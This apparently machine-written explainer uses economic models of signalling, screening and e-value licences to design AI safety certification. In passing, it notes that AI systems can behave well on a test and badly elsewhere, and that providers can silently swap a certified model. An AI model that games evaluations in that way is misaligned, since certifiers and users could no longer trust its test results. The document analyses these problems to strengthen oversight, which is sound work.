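# Designing AI safety certification and audit regimes that separate safe from unsafe systems

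## The problem a safety certificate is meant to solve

A safety certificate for artificial intelligence (AI) is a public statement that an AI system, or the company that developed it, has met a stated safety requirement. A certifier, which may be a private firm, a non-profit or a public agency, runs the tests and decides whether to issue the certificate. People already rely on similar outside checks when they buy consumer products or food, or read company accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of these.

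The developer knows the most about an AI system, including how it was trained, which internal tests went badly, and what the safety staff advised before release. The certifier knows the results of its own tests and whatever the developer has shown it. Everyone else has the certificate and the developer's publicity. Brundage and colleagues include users, insurers, investors and policymakers in this last group, and point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the missing detail is confidential for good reason, so publishing more would give outsiders only part of what they lack.

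A safety certificate is useful to outsiders only if safe systems usually get it and unsafe ones usually do not. Here, a developer is a safe type if its system meets the requirement and an unsafe type if its system falls short. The certifier needs a test because it cannot observe a developer's type directly.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

People often use these terms interchangeably, but they refer to different activities. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have evaluated AI models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

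An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices, usually with access to non-public information. For example, if a company states that it used less than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, an auditor would review its records of computer use and interview its staff to verify this.

Certification ends in a public decision. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes certification for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own and increasingly hand work to one another. An independent party would test an agent and sign a statement of the result, which the agent would present to others as a credential until it expired.

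A certificate reduces evaluation scores and long, heavily qualified audit reports to a pass. This makes it useful to people who will never read the report, but also makes it easy to infer more than the findings support. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that a certificate should contain only claims that someone can feasibly know to be true, given the state of the science. It warns that certification could create a false sense of security where testers cannot offer meaningful guarantees.

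### Adverse selection

The economic theory behind safety certificates began with used cars. An owner who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is sound or a "lemon" (a defective car), but a buyer cannot tell. Sound cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, as Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). That price is too low for owners of sound cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left on sale are lemons. Economists call it adverse selection when the terms of a market attract the sellers buyers most want to avoid.

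Akerlof gave an example in which the market vanishes altogether. Car quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price p up to 2, only owners who value their car at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. To a buyer who can't tell the cars apart, one of them is worth 0.75p on average, which is less than the price. Raising the price brings in better cars, but never enough to make buying worthwhile, and above 2 every car is already on offer, so nobody trades. If owners knew as little as buyers about individual cars, the average quality on offer would be 1 and cars would sell at a price between 1 and 1.5.

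AI developers are in a similar position. A company that spends months on safety work has higher costs than a rival that makes the same claims without doing the work, and a customer who cannot tell them apart will pay both the same. Brundage and colleagues call the markets for frontier AI, the most capable systems, "prone to adverse selection" for this reason. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) likewise states that developers have no standard way to show that their systems are trustworthy, and that buyers, regulators and investors cannot consistently reward the ones that are.

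AI safety is harder for buyers to judge than the quality of a used car, because a car's defects soon become apparent. *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024), a post on an economics blog, suggests that AI safety may be a "credence" characteristic, which users cannot judge even after using the product. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters may never learn that it would also have helped a stranger build a weapon. The harm might also fall on people who never bought the product, which gives even well-informed buyers less reason to pay for safety.

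Akerlof noted that when buyers can't tell good products from bad, markets develop institutions to help them, such as guarantees, brand names, and the licences and diplomas that certify workers' skills. A safety certificate is another such institution. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) offers some evidence that even a crude one can help. It simulated a market in which people chose among good and bad AI systems with varying amounts of information about them. A simple badge could cut the adoption of bad systems, provided that low-accuracy labels reliably flagged them. The main difficulty in designing a safety certificate is making it flag unsafe systems that reliably.

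### Signalling and screening

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses a model of education to show how a good seller could prove its quality when a bad one can make all the same claims. Workers in Group I produce 1 unit of value and workers in Group II produce 2. The employer cannot tell the groups apart, but it can see how much education, y, each worker has. Education does not affect productivity in this model. It costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker only y/2, because the abler worker finds it easier.

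Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. A Group I worker does not get the education if 1 is more than 2 − y\*, so y\* must be above 1. A Group II worker gets it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1, so y\* must be below 2. If y\* is between 1 and 2, only Group II workers get the education, and the employer is right to believe that educated workers are more able. This is an example of signalling, in which the better-informed side takes a costly step to reveal what it knows.

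Two details of the example matter for certificates. First, the sorting works only because education costs Group II less. If it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing. Second, within the range that works, a harder requirement sorts workers no better than an easier one. Raising y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 leaves the sorting unchanged and costs each Group II worker an extra 0.4.

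*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) shows how an insurer can sort its customers when it does not know which ones are accident-prone. The insurer offers a choice between full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. Accident-prone customers value full cover enough to pay the higher premium, while careful customers take the cheaper policy and bear part of the risk themselves. This is screening, in which the uninformed side sets terms that lead the informed side to reveal what it knows through its choices. *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1990) distinguishes screening, where the uninformed side moves first, from signalling, where the informed side does.

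An outcome is separating if safe and unsafe types behave differently, so that an observer can tell them apart, and pooling if they behave alike. Both can occur in the same market. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize shared by Akerlof, Spence and Stiglitz, points out that the workers in Spence's model can also pool. If employers expect education to mean nothing, they pay everyone the average wage, so no one bothers to study and employers never see evidence that would correct their expectation. A certificate that buyers ignore could fail in the same way, even if the test behind it is good.

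Separation also tends to burden the low-risk party. In the insurance model, low-risk customers go without full cover only because high-risk customers exist, and the high-risk customers gain nothing from this. Rothschild and Stiglitz observe that everyone could be better off if high-risk customers admitted their risk. Safe AI developers are in a similar position because they pay for tests that nobody would need if unsafe developers admitted to being unsafe.

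AI certification is mainly a form of screening. The certifier publishes a requirement, a set of tests and a fee, and developers decide whether to apply. A developer that opens its model to outside researchers unasked is signalling instead. The insurer in the screening model doesn't examine customers and relies only on their choices to sort them. A certifier also tests applicants, so an unsafe developer can be screened out either because it decides not to apply or because it applies and fails.

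### Hidden type and hidden action

So far, the developer's type has been fixed before any testing. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called this kind of problem hidden information and distinguished it from hidden action, where one side cannot observe what the other does. The older names are adverse selection and moral hazard, respectively. In the standard insurance examples, a life insurer faces hidden information when some customers know that they are likely to die young, and a fire insurer faces hidden action when a policyholder, once covered, grows careless with matches or even sets the fire.

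For an AI certificate, the hidden type is a system that is already unsafe when the developer applies. Hidden action occurs after certification, when a developer with a sound system cuts the team that watches for misuse, or trains the model further and skips the safety tests. Mittal notes that a provider can also silently swap the model while leaving its advertisement unchanged. A test done before certification cannot detect these later changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

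### False passes, false fails and the pool of applicants

A certifier that relies on tests will sometimes certify an unsafe system (a false pass) and sometimes refuse a safe one (a false fail). If a safe system passes with probability q_S and an unsafe one with probability q_U, the false-pass rate is q_U and the false-fail rate is 1 − q_S.

The false-pass rate for AI systems can be high. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a flawed model would produce no harmful output during red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke such output. Suppose a model produces harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts, and the safety requirement rules this out. If the prompts are roughly independent, the model would still produce no harmful output on AdvBench, a public set of 520 test prompts, 59.4% of the time. Bringing that figure below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts,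 more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight test sets in the review.

A certifier can pass fewer unsafe systems by demanding a safety margin, but it then refuses more safe ones. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of certification for AI agents, considers a certifier that measures risk with some error and requires high confidence that the measured risk will fall under a published ceiling. This makes the effective ceiling lower than the published one. If the published ceiling is 10, the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the certifier requires 95% confidence, the effective ceiling is about 8.4. An agent whose true risk is 9 meets the published standard but does not qualify. Because some unsafe agents still get through, *Delegation Rights* also calls for monitoring, liability and suspension rules after certification.

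Even when a test's two error rates are known exactly, how far to trust a certificate also depends on how many applicants are unsafe. The table compares two hypothetical pools of 100 applicants, one with 10 unsafe and the other with 60, under a test with a 20% false-pass rate and a 10% false-fail rate.

| Applicants | Safe systems certified | Unsafe systems certified | Wrong certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
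| 90 safe, 10 unsafe | 81 | 2 | 2 of 83 (2.4%) |
| 40 safe, 60 unsafe | 36 | 12 | 12 of 48 (25%) |

The test is the same in both rows. What changed is who applied, and this alone took the certificate from wrong about one time in 40 to wrong one time in four. In general, if a share u of applicants is unsafe, the share of certificates that are wrong is

u·q_U / (u·q_U + (1 − u)·q_S).

With these error rates, half of all certificates would go to unsafe systems if about 82% of applicants were unsafe. The accuracy of refusals also depends on the mix of applicants. In the mostly safe pool, the certifier refuses 9 safe systems and 8 unsafe ones, so slightly more than half of its refusals are wrong.

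If the applicants are bad enough and the certifier is lax enough, a certificate can be a reason for distrust. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the case of TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

The 10 and the 60 in the table were assumed. In a real scheme, the mix of applicants depends on the fee, how often each type passes, and how much the certificate is worth in sales or in permission to release. An unsafe developer will apply if it expects to profit, and a safe one may stay away if the test is expensive or fails too many safe systems. Anyone designing a certificate therefore has to work out who will apply, who will pass, and how the terms of the scheme will change both.

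## When a test makes unsafe developers stay away

A developer deciding whether to apply for a certificate compares the cost with the likely gain. The entry cost, C, is everything it spends on applying, including fees, staff, computing power and delay. The certificate value, V, is what it gains from holding the certificate, such as sales, permission to release or protection in court. The developer pays C before it knows the result and does not get it back if the system fails. A safe system passes with probability q_S and an unsafe one with probability q_U, so a safe developer expects a profit of q_S·V − C and an unsafe developer expects q_U·V − C.

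Suppose that developers know their own type and care only about their average profit. Then a safe type applies if

q_S·V ≥ C

and an unsafe type stays away if

q_U·V ≤ C.

The second inequality is the deterrence condition. (A developer that expects exactly zero could go either way, so assume it does what the certifier would want.) Dividing both inequalities by V gives

q_U ≤ C/V ≤ q_S.

The entry cost, as a share of the certificate's value, has to lie between the unsafe developers' probability of passing, q_U, and the safe developers' probability, q_S. If it is below q_U, unsafe developers apply too. If it is above q_S, nobody applies.

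When both conditions hold, every certificate goes to a safe system, however many unsafe developers there are. In the earlier table, 60 of the 100 applicants were unsafe and a quarter of the certificates went to unsafe systems. If applying had cost between 20% and 90% of the certificate's value (the test's pass rates for unsafe and safe systems), those 60 would not have applied.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derived this link between a test's error rate and the applicant's payoff for the approval of new drugs. Regulators conventionally allow a useless drug at most a 5% chance of passing a trial. In Tetenov's model, the right figure is the cost of the trial divided by the benefit of approval. An earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), points out that anyone can think up thousands of worthless school reforms,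 so the supply of bad proposals is almost unlimited. If bad proposals arrived regardless of the test, a regulator unwilling to accept any expected loss would have to reject everything. But if their backers must first pay for a trial, an imperfect test is enough to keep them away.

### Why the two types would choose differently

A flat entry fee can't separate safe developers from unsafe ones if both pass with the same probability q and gain the same value V from passing. Both expect to gain qV − C from applying, where C is the fee, so they always make the same choice. If V is $100 million and q is 80%, both apply when the fee is below $80 million, and neither applies when it is above that.

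One way to separate safe from unsafe developers is to make the certificate cost the unsafe ones more. In Spence's model, education costs less productive workers twice as much. Economists call the general principle the single-crossing condition: each extra unit of the signal costs the better type less than the worse type. The name comes from a graph of pay against education, where each curve joins the combinations that one type of worker finds equally attractive. Less productive workers have steeper curves because they need a bigger raise for each extra year of study, so a curve for one type crosses a curve for the other only once. An employer can then find a combination of education and pay that more productive workers accept and less productive workers refuse.

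For a certificate with the same pass probability q for everyone, this kind of separation requires

C_S ≤ qV ≤ C_U,

where C_S and C_U are the entry costs of the safe and unsafe types. A certificate that obliged developers to repair every flaw the testers found might have this property, since a system with more flaws would need more repairs.

A test can also separate safe from unsafe developers when both pay the same entry cost, provided that unsafe developers pass less often. If a developer can keep applying until it passes, and each attempt is independent, it needs 1/q attempts on average and spends C/q, where q is the pass rate and C is the entry cost. With an entry cost of $10 million and pass rates of 80% for safe developers and 5% for unsafe ones, a certificate costs a safe developer $12.5 million on average and an unsafe developer $200 million. This gap has the same effect as Spence's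 difference in costs. If the certificate is worth more than $12.5 million and less than $200 million, only safe developers apply.

Tetenov's draft adds a case in which a fee works without any test. If a good product earns more than a bad one once approved, the regulator can set the fee at what a product with no benefit would earn, and only backers of better products will pay. This might work for products whose quality customers soon discover. It is less promising for AI safety, which customers often cannot judge even after using a system. The examples below therefore assume that the certificate is worth the same to safe and unsafe developers.

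### The drug-trial example

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how the value of approval changes who applies. In the example, a company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. An ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval and an effective one has an 80% chance. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not.

If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to gain 5% of that, or $5 million, from a trial that costs $10 million. It would lose $5 million on average, so it does not run the trial. A company with an effective drug expects to make $70 million. Because only companies with effective drugs run trials, every approved drug is effective.

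If approval is worth $1 billion, the ineffective drug brings in $50 million on average and costs $10 million to test, so its owner expects a $40 million profit and runs the trial. Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one. On average, the regulator approves one ineffective drug (5% of 20) and 0.8 of an effective one, so 56% of approvals (1 in 1.8) are wrong. The trial and its error rates haven't changed, but the ratio of trial cost to approval value (C/V) has fallen from 10% to 1%, which is below the 5% false-pass rate.

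The regulator can restore deterrence with a stricter test. If an ineffective drug has only a 0.5% chance of approval, its owner would receive $5 million on average from a trial that costs $10 million, so the owner stays away again.

Bates and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules. They assume a company spends $50 million on final-stage trials of a placebo, a drug it knows does nothing. The table gives the company's expected profit.

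| Approval rule | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both must succeed | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | about zero | $450 million |
| Two trials, either may succeed | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

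The two-trial rule deters bluffing for all but the most lucrative drugs. The loosest rule barely deters it even for a $1 billion drug. That rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, though Bates and colleagues note that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another did not.

Deterrence also depends on applicants paying for every attempt. Tetenov's lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), point out that if one trial is a losing bet, so is running many trials and submitting the best result. This no longer holds if one payment covers several attempts. In the $100 million example, three independent trials for a single $10 million fee would give an ineffective drug a 14.3% chance of at least one success, turning an expected loss of $5 million into an expected profit of about $4.3 million. Viviano, Wüthrich and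 Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, reach a similar conclusion for studies that test many hypotheses at once. The regulator needs to tighten the threshold when research costs the same regardless of the number of hypotheses, but not when the cost rises in proportion to that number. A certifier that lets developers resubmit a system for free should therefore use the chance of passing at least once across all attempts as q_U.

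### A hypothetical AI assessment

A cheap test is less likely to deter unsafe developers when the release is valuable. Suppose an AI developer must pass a $2 million safety assessment before it can release a model worth $5 billion. The ratio of the test's cost to the release's value, C/V, is then 0.0004, so the assessment deters an unsafe developer only if an unsafe model passes at most once in 2,500 attempts. The cost of training the model doesn't add to the deterrent, because the developer has already spent that money whether or not it applies. Delay adds little, because a developer that can't release without the certificate would earn nothing by staying away, so it loses nothing extra by waiting for the result.

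At a false-pass rate of 5%, an unsafe developer can expect to earn $250 million from an assessment that costs $2 million. To deter it, the certifier could try to cut the false-pass rate to 1 in 2,500, but this would be hard for AI systems, which can behave well on a test and badly elsewhere. The certifier could also raise the cost of the assessment to $250 million, but safe developers would have to pay that too. Bates and colleagues propose reducing the payoff from passing by letting applicants earn more only as their evidence gets stronger. They measure that strength with e-values, which are statistics whose average is at most 1 if the product is bad.

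Another option is to charge developers for failing. If a developer that fails pays a penalty F on top of the entry cost, an unsafe type stays away when

q_U·V − C − (1 − q_U)·F ≤ 0,

which means that

F ≥ (q_U·V − C) / (1 − q_U).

In the example, the penalty must be at least $248 million divided by 0.95, or about $261 million. A safe type still applies as long as

F ≤ (q_S·V − C) / (1 − q_S).

If safe models pass 90% of the time, the upper limit is about $45 billion, so there is plenty of room between the two.

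The $261 million penalty would cost safe developers much less on average than a $250 million entry cost. They would fail the test only 10% of the time, so they would pay about $26 million on average. Unsafe developers would pay the penalty 95% of the time. The penalty therefore creates the difference in costs that Spence assumed in his model.

However, a penalty deters only developers that can pay it. If an unsafe start-up has $50 million and closes after failing, it can lose at most that $50 million plus the fee, so it still expects a profit of about $200 million. The certifier could require a deposit before testing begins, but a safe start-up might be unable to raise it. The certifier must also prevent developers from withdrawing once a test starts going badly. Otherwise an unsafe developer could pay the $2 million fee, see the early results and pull out before it officially failed.

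### Small safe developers

A certification cost that deters unsafe developers can also shut out small developers with safe systems. If a certificate is worth $5 million to a small firm and costs $10 million to seek, the firm loses money even if it is certain to pass. A safe developer applies only if the certificate's value, V, is at least C/q_S, the cost of seeking it divided by the chance of passing. At an 80% pass rate, that is $12.5 million. If the certificate is compulsory, the firm can't sell its system. If it is voluntary, the firm can sell without one, but customers may take the missing certificate as a sign that the system is unsafe.

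The certifier could lower the entry cost for everyone. To attract the small firm at an 80% pass rate, it would have to cut the cost from $10 million to $4 million, perhaps with a public subsidy. But at a false-pass rate of 5%, a $10 million cost deters unsafe developers for whom a certificate is worth less than $200 million, and cutting the cost to $4 million lowers that threshold to $80 million. An unsafe developer for whom a certificate is worth $150 million would expect to lose $2.5 million by applying at the original cost, but to gain $3.5 million at the lower one.

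Scaling the entry cost to the value of the certificate would be better. Suppose every developer pays 10% of that value. The small firm pays $500,000, and a developer whose certificate is worth $5 billion pays $500 million. If safe developers pass 80% of the time and unsafe ones pass 5% of the time, safe developers of every size apply and unsafe ones stay away, because 10% lies between the two pass rates. Someone else has to cover the rest of the cost of testing small firms, but this subsidy does not weaken deterrence.

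However, the certifier has to know V. If an unsafe developer claims that a certificate really worth $100 million to it is worth only $5 million, it pays $500,000 for an expected gain of $5 million. A large company might also apply through a small subsidiary. Charging a share of later sales would avoid having to estimate V in advance, but it would do little to deter anyone, because a developer that failed would owe nothing. The certifier might base discounts on revenue, number of users or the computing power used in training, but the measure has to be hard for unsafe developers with a lot at stake to fake.

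The US Orphan Drug Act tried to encourage treatments for rare diseases. Tetenov's slides describe it as lowering the cost of trials and raising the reward for approval. Both changes make it easier for a company with a good drug to take part, but they also reduce C/V, the ratio of that cost to that reward, so the same test deters fewer companies with bad drugs. This may be a reasonable trade where trials are expensive and the market is small, because C/V starts out high.

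A certifier that sets prices to maximise its revenue could make exclusion worse. Chopra's *Employer Competition and Certification* models a monopoly certifier that sells tests to job applicants who know their own ability better than it does. If the applicants' average ability is low enough, the certifier earns the most by excluding some of them. Its pricing also makes the tests less informative. Discounts for small developers are therefore likely to work better if the certifier does not depend on those developers for income.

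### How strict the test should be

If developers know whether their systems are safe, a certifier that pushes the false-pass rate far below C/V would do more harm than good. Developers of unsafe systems already stay away once the rate is below C/V, so a stricter test deters no more of them. But it fails more safe systems, and some of their developers will stop applying.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows that this holds in a more realistic model. Product quality varies by degrees, and each applicant chooses how large a trial to run, paying a fixed cost plus an amount for each participant. The regulator sets a p-value threshold, which is roughly the chance that it approves a product no better than those already on sale. It wants to avoid approving bad products and missing good ones, including those whose makers never apply.

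Hossain and colleagues define a critical threshold at which a company whose product is only as good as existing ones would just break even by applying. Below this threshold, no company with a worse product applies, so there are no wrong approvals to prevent and a stricter test can only lose good products. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, whatever the mix of products and however much the regulator dislikes each kind of error. It can be higher if the regulator will accept some bad products to get more good ones. Tetenov's 2014 draft has a similar result for a regulator with some idea of the mix of applicants. The best test is looser than C/V, but gets closer to it as the share of potential applicants with bad proposals approaches 100%.

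Hossain and colleagues also find that a company whose product is worse than the existing one always chooses the smallest trial allowed, since a larger trial costs more and is more likely to expose the product. If AI developers could choose how much testing to undergo, the certifier would need to set a minimum that was demanding enough by itself.

A certifier can also misread its own records. When the regulator loosens the test, makers of slightly better-than-average products start to apply, and these products often fail. The failure rate among good applicants can therefore rise even though the regulator is missing fewer good products overall. Tetenov's draft points out that potential applicants who stay away never appear in the regulator's data. If nearly everyone who applies for an AI safety certificate passes, the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the scheme has deterred all the unsafe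 developers or is passing them.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether existing drug tests are strict enough, largely because they count different costs. In slides, Tetenov divides an average final-stage trial cost of $119.2 million by an average profit of $802 million to get a permissible error rate of 14.9%. The rate falls to 2.7% for drugs in the top tenth by sales, which sell 5.5 times as much as average. Hossain and colleagues include research and development in the fixed cost, with a median of about $650 million for cancer drugs. They put the critical threshold between 10% and 20% for a cancer drug with revenue of $5 billion. Bates and colleagues count only $50 million for the trials, so only an error rate of 0.5% or less would deter a company with $10 billion at stake.

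Which cost to use depends on when the company learns that its product is bad. The whole cost of development can deter a company that knows before it starts, but only the cost of the final trial can deter one that finds out just before that trial. An AI developer may well discover a safety problem after training, when the assessment is the only large expense left, so it is safer to use the cost of the assessment alone.

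Another disagreement is about how much applicants know. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends an error rate of about C/4V for drug trials, a quarter of Tetenov's limit, to keep the share of approved drugs that are ineffective to about 25%. The stricter figure makes sense if companies are unsure whether their drugs work, because a company that thinks its drug will probably fail may still find a trial worth running.

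### Applicants who dislike risk

We have assumed so far that developers care only about average profit. But many companies are risk-averse and would turn down a gamble that is likely to lose them money, even if its average return is slightly positive. Bates and colleagues show that a test strict enough to deter a risk-neutral company with a bad product will also deter a risk-averse one. It may also deter some companies with good products, because they could still fail the test and lose the entry cost.

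Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, work out how much looser the test can be when applicants are risk-averse. In one of their simulations, a company with wealth of 20 can pay 10 for a chance at a reward of 100. If it is risk-neutral and certain that its product is bad, it applies once the chance of passing exceeds 10%. At the highest level of risk aversion they consider, that threshold rises to about 22% under their formula.

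They also estimate the largest possible share of wrong approvals under simplified FDA rules, assuming that a trial costs $200 million and a company has $5 billion. For a drug that would earn $25 billion if effective, at most 38.8% of approvals would be wrong under the one-trial rule with a 0.5% error rate if companies are risk-neutral, and at most 22.9% if they are highly risk-averse. With a 5% error rate, the limits rise to 88.6% and 78.3%, so most approvals could be wrong even if companies are highly risk-averse.

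A certifier that relies on these figures could misjudge how strict its test should be. Shi and colleagues warn that if it mistakes risk-averse applicants for risk-neutral ones, it may set a test so strict that nobody finds it worth applying. If it overestimates their caution, it may set a test too lenient to deter unsafe developers.

Losing the cost of a typical assessment would probably not worry a large AI developer much. In the hypothetical example with a $2 million assessment and a $5 billion release, suppose the developer also has $5 billion of its own and is as risk-averse as the most cautious companies in the simulations. By the same formula, the highest false-pass rate that would deter it rises only from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 1,900. A struggling start-up could be harder to deter than either kind of company in the model. If it will close anyway unless its next system sells, it may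 be willing to spend its last $2 million on a test it expects to fail.

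## Licences that grow with the evidence

A pass-or-fail certificate gives a developer that barely passes the same reward as one that passes easily. Bates and colleagues propose a licence that lets a developer earn more the better its test result. The licence could cap earnings directly, or cap something that limits them, such as the number of customers. They call the arrangement a statistical contract, and it works as follows:

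1. The certifier publishes a menu of licences and the developer picks one. Each licence is a rule, f, that fixes the permitted earnings for every possible test result.
2. The developer pays the entry cost, C.
3. The test produces a result, Z. Safe and unsafe systems produce each result with different probabilities.
4. The developer may earn up to f(Z) from the system.

The developer has to pick its licence before the test, because if it chose afterwards it would take whichever one allowed the most. It can also decline the contract, in which case it pays and earns nothing.

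Suppose that a test costs $10 million and has three possible results. The table shows one licence that the certifier might offer.

| Result | Chance if unsafe | Chance if safe | Safe chance ÷ unsafe chance | Permitted earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | $1.25 million |
| Fair | 15% | 30% | 2 | $20 million |
| Good | 5% | 60% | 12 | $120 million |

An unsafe developer can expect to earn 80% of $1.25 million, plus 15% of $20 million, plus 5% of $120 million, which comes to $10 million. That only covers the cost of the test, so an unsafe developer has no reason to apply. A safe developer can expect to earn about $78 million, or $68 million after paying for the test.

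The ratios in the fourth column, which statisticians call likelihood ratios, are e-values. They are never negative, and their average for an unsafe system is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 12 = 1, the highest average an e-value can have for such a system. A large e-value is evidence that the system is safe, because an unsafe system can get an e-value of 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Otherwise its average would be above 1. The name "e-value" is only a few years old, but statisticians have used the idea for most of a century, as Ramdas and Wang note in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025).

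Bates and colleagues prove that a licence deters unsafe developers exactly when f/C, the permitted earnings divided by the entry cost, is an e-value. An unsafe developer's expected profit is E[f(Z)] − C, where E[·] means the average over possible test results. The developer expects no profit when

E[f(Z)/C] ≤ 1.

Permitted earnings are never negative, so this is the definition of an e-value. If there are several kinds of unsafe system, the inequality must hold for each kind and for every licence on the menu.

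A pass-or-fail certificate is a special case. It is worth V with probability q_U and nothing otherwise, so the average of f/C is q_U·V/C. This is at most 1 when q_U ≤ C/V, which is the deterrence condition again.

### How a developer would choose

Bates and colleagues suggest offering every licence that deters unsafe developers. There are infinitely many, but the certifier doesn't have to list them because each developer can propose one. The certifier then checks that an unsafe system would earn no more than C from it on average.

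A safe developer would usually propose an all-or-nothing licence. If it could earn at most $200 million from its system, it would do best to ask for $200 million after a good result and nothing otherwise. An unsafe developer would expect to earn 5% of that, or $10 million, so the certifier can allow this licence. The safe developer would expect to earn 60%, or $120 million, which is more than the $78 million from the licence in the table.

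A developer that could earn only $50 million would instead choose a lower cap of $50 million in return for an easier test, which a system passes with either a fair or a good result. An unsafe system passes 20% of the time, so its developer's expected earnings would again be $10 million. A safe system passes 90% of the time, which raises expected earnings to $45 million.

Unlike a fee proportional to the certificate's value, this menu works even if the certifier doesn't know that value. If the larger developer pretended to be small, it would get the easier test but could earn only $50 million. But the menu doesn't help a firm whose market is worth less than the $10 million test.

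The certifier does need to know how unsafe systems perform on the test, and it can't take the developer's word for this. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal-Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, considers a test that produces a noisy number, which averages zero or less for a bad product and more than zero for a good one. Suppose the certifier lets developers state how noisy their results are. The developer of an unsafe system, whose results average zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, claims an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. By Ramdas's formula, the supposed e-value would then average about 1.87, so the developer would expect to earn $18.7 million from a $10 million test.

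The licence therefore has to deter unsafe developers at every level of noise, whatever they claim. Ramdas constructs licences that do this and also pay a safe developer the most, on average, when it truthfully states how good its system is. Ordinary likelihood ratios lack this second property. With no cap on earnings, every safe developer would earn the most by exaggerating how good its system is.

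### Why deterrence is the best policy in the worst case

A certifier may not know how many potential applicants are unsafe. Bates and colleagues therefore judge each menu by how well it would do with the worst possible mix of developers. They prove that a menu is optimal by this standard if and only if it deters every unsafe type of developer.

The worst mix is one in which every developer is unsafe. The certifier's best outcome is then that nobody applies, which they count as zero. A menu that deters unsafe developers achieves this, and can only do better if some developers are safe. Any other menu lets some type of unsafe developer profit, so it does harm when enough developers are of that type.

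The proof relies on the same assumptions about developers as the deterrence condition. It also assumes that licensing a safe system never does harm, that licensing an unsafe one always does, and that the benefit from a safe system has an upper limit. A certifier that knew most developers were safe might reasonably prefer a looser menu.

This is a weak standard, because a menu so strict that nobody applied would also score zero in the worst case. Bates and colleagues therefore compare only the menus that deter unsafe developers. Of these, the full menu of e-values attracts the largest number of safe developers. It is also best for the certifier if the benefit from a safe system rises linearly with its permitted earnings. Bates and colleagues consider this plausible for drugs, because a drug that helps more patients also sells more.

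### Releasing a system in stages

An AI developer could release a system to a few customers first, keep testing it, and release it more widely if the results are good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend statistical contracts to cases like this, where evidence builds up over time and the developer can stop whenever it likes.

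A developer that watches the results come in could stop testing at a lucky moment. The certifier therefore uses an e-process, a running score whose average for an unsafe system is at most 1 even if the developer uses the results to decide when to stop.

For example, suppose unsafe systems handle at most 90% of test scenarios correctly, safe ones handle 99%, and the scenarios are independent. The score starts at 1. The certifier multiplies it by 1.1 for each scenario the system handles correctly and by 0.1 for each error. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The average is lower for a worse system, so no developer of an unsafe system can expect the score to rise.

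Chugg and colleagues describe two ways to reward the developer. With deferred rewards, the developer receives its whole reward at the end, based on its final score. This contract deters unsafe developers exactly when the reward divided by C is an e-process. With incremental rewards, the developer earns money along the way and keeps it even if its score later falls. The certifier can't simply base these rewards on the highest score so far, because an unsafe system's score will sometimes rise by luck before it falls.

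One solution is to set milestones. The developer receives a reward r_1 when its score first reaches a_1, a further r_2 when it first reaches a_2, and so on. The certifier chooses these so that

r_1/a_1 + r_2/a_2 + … ≤ C.

This works because, by Ville's inequality, an unsafe system's score has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a. An unsafe developer therefore expects at most r_1/a_1 from the first milestone, r_2/a_2 from the second, and no more than C in total.

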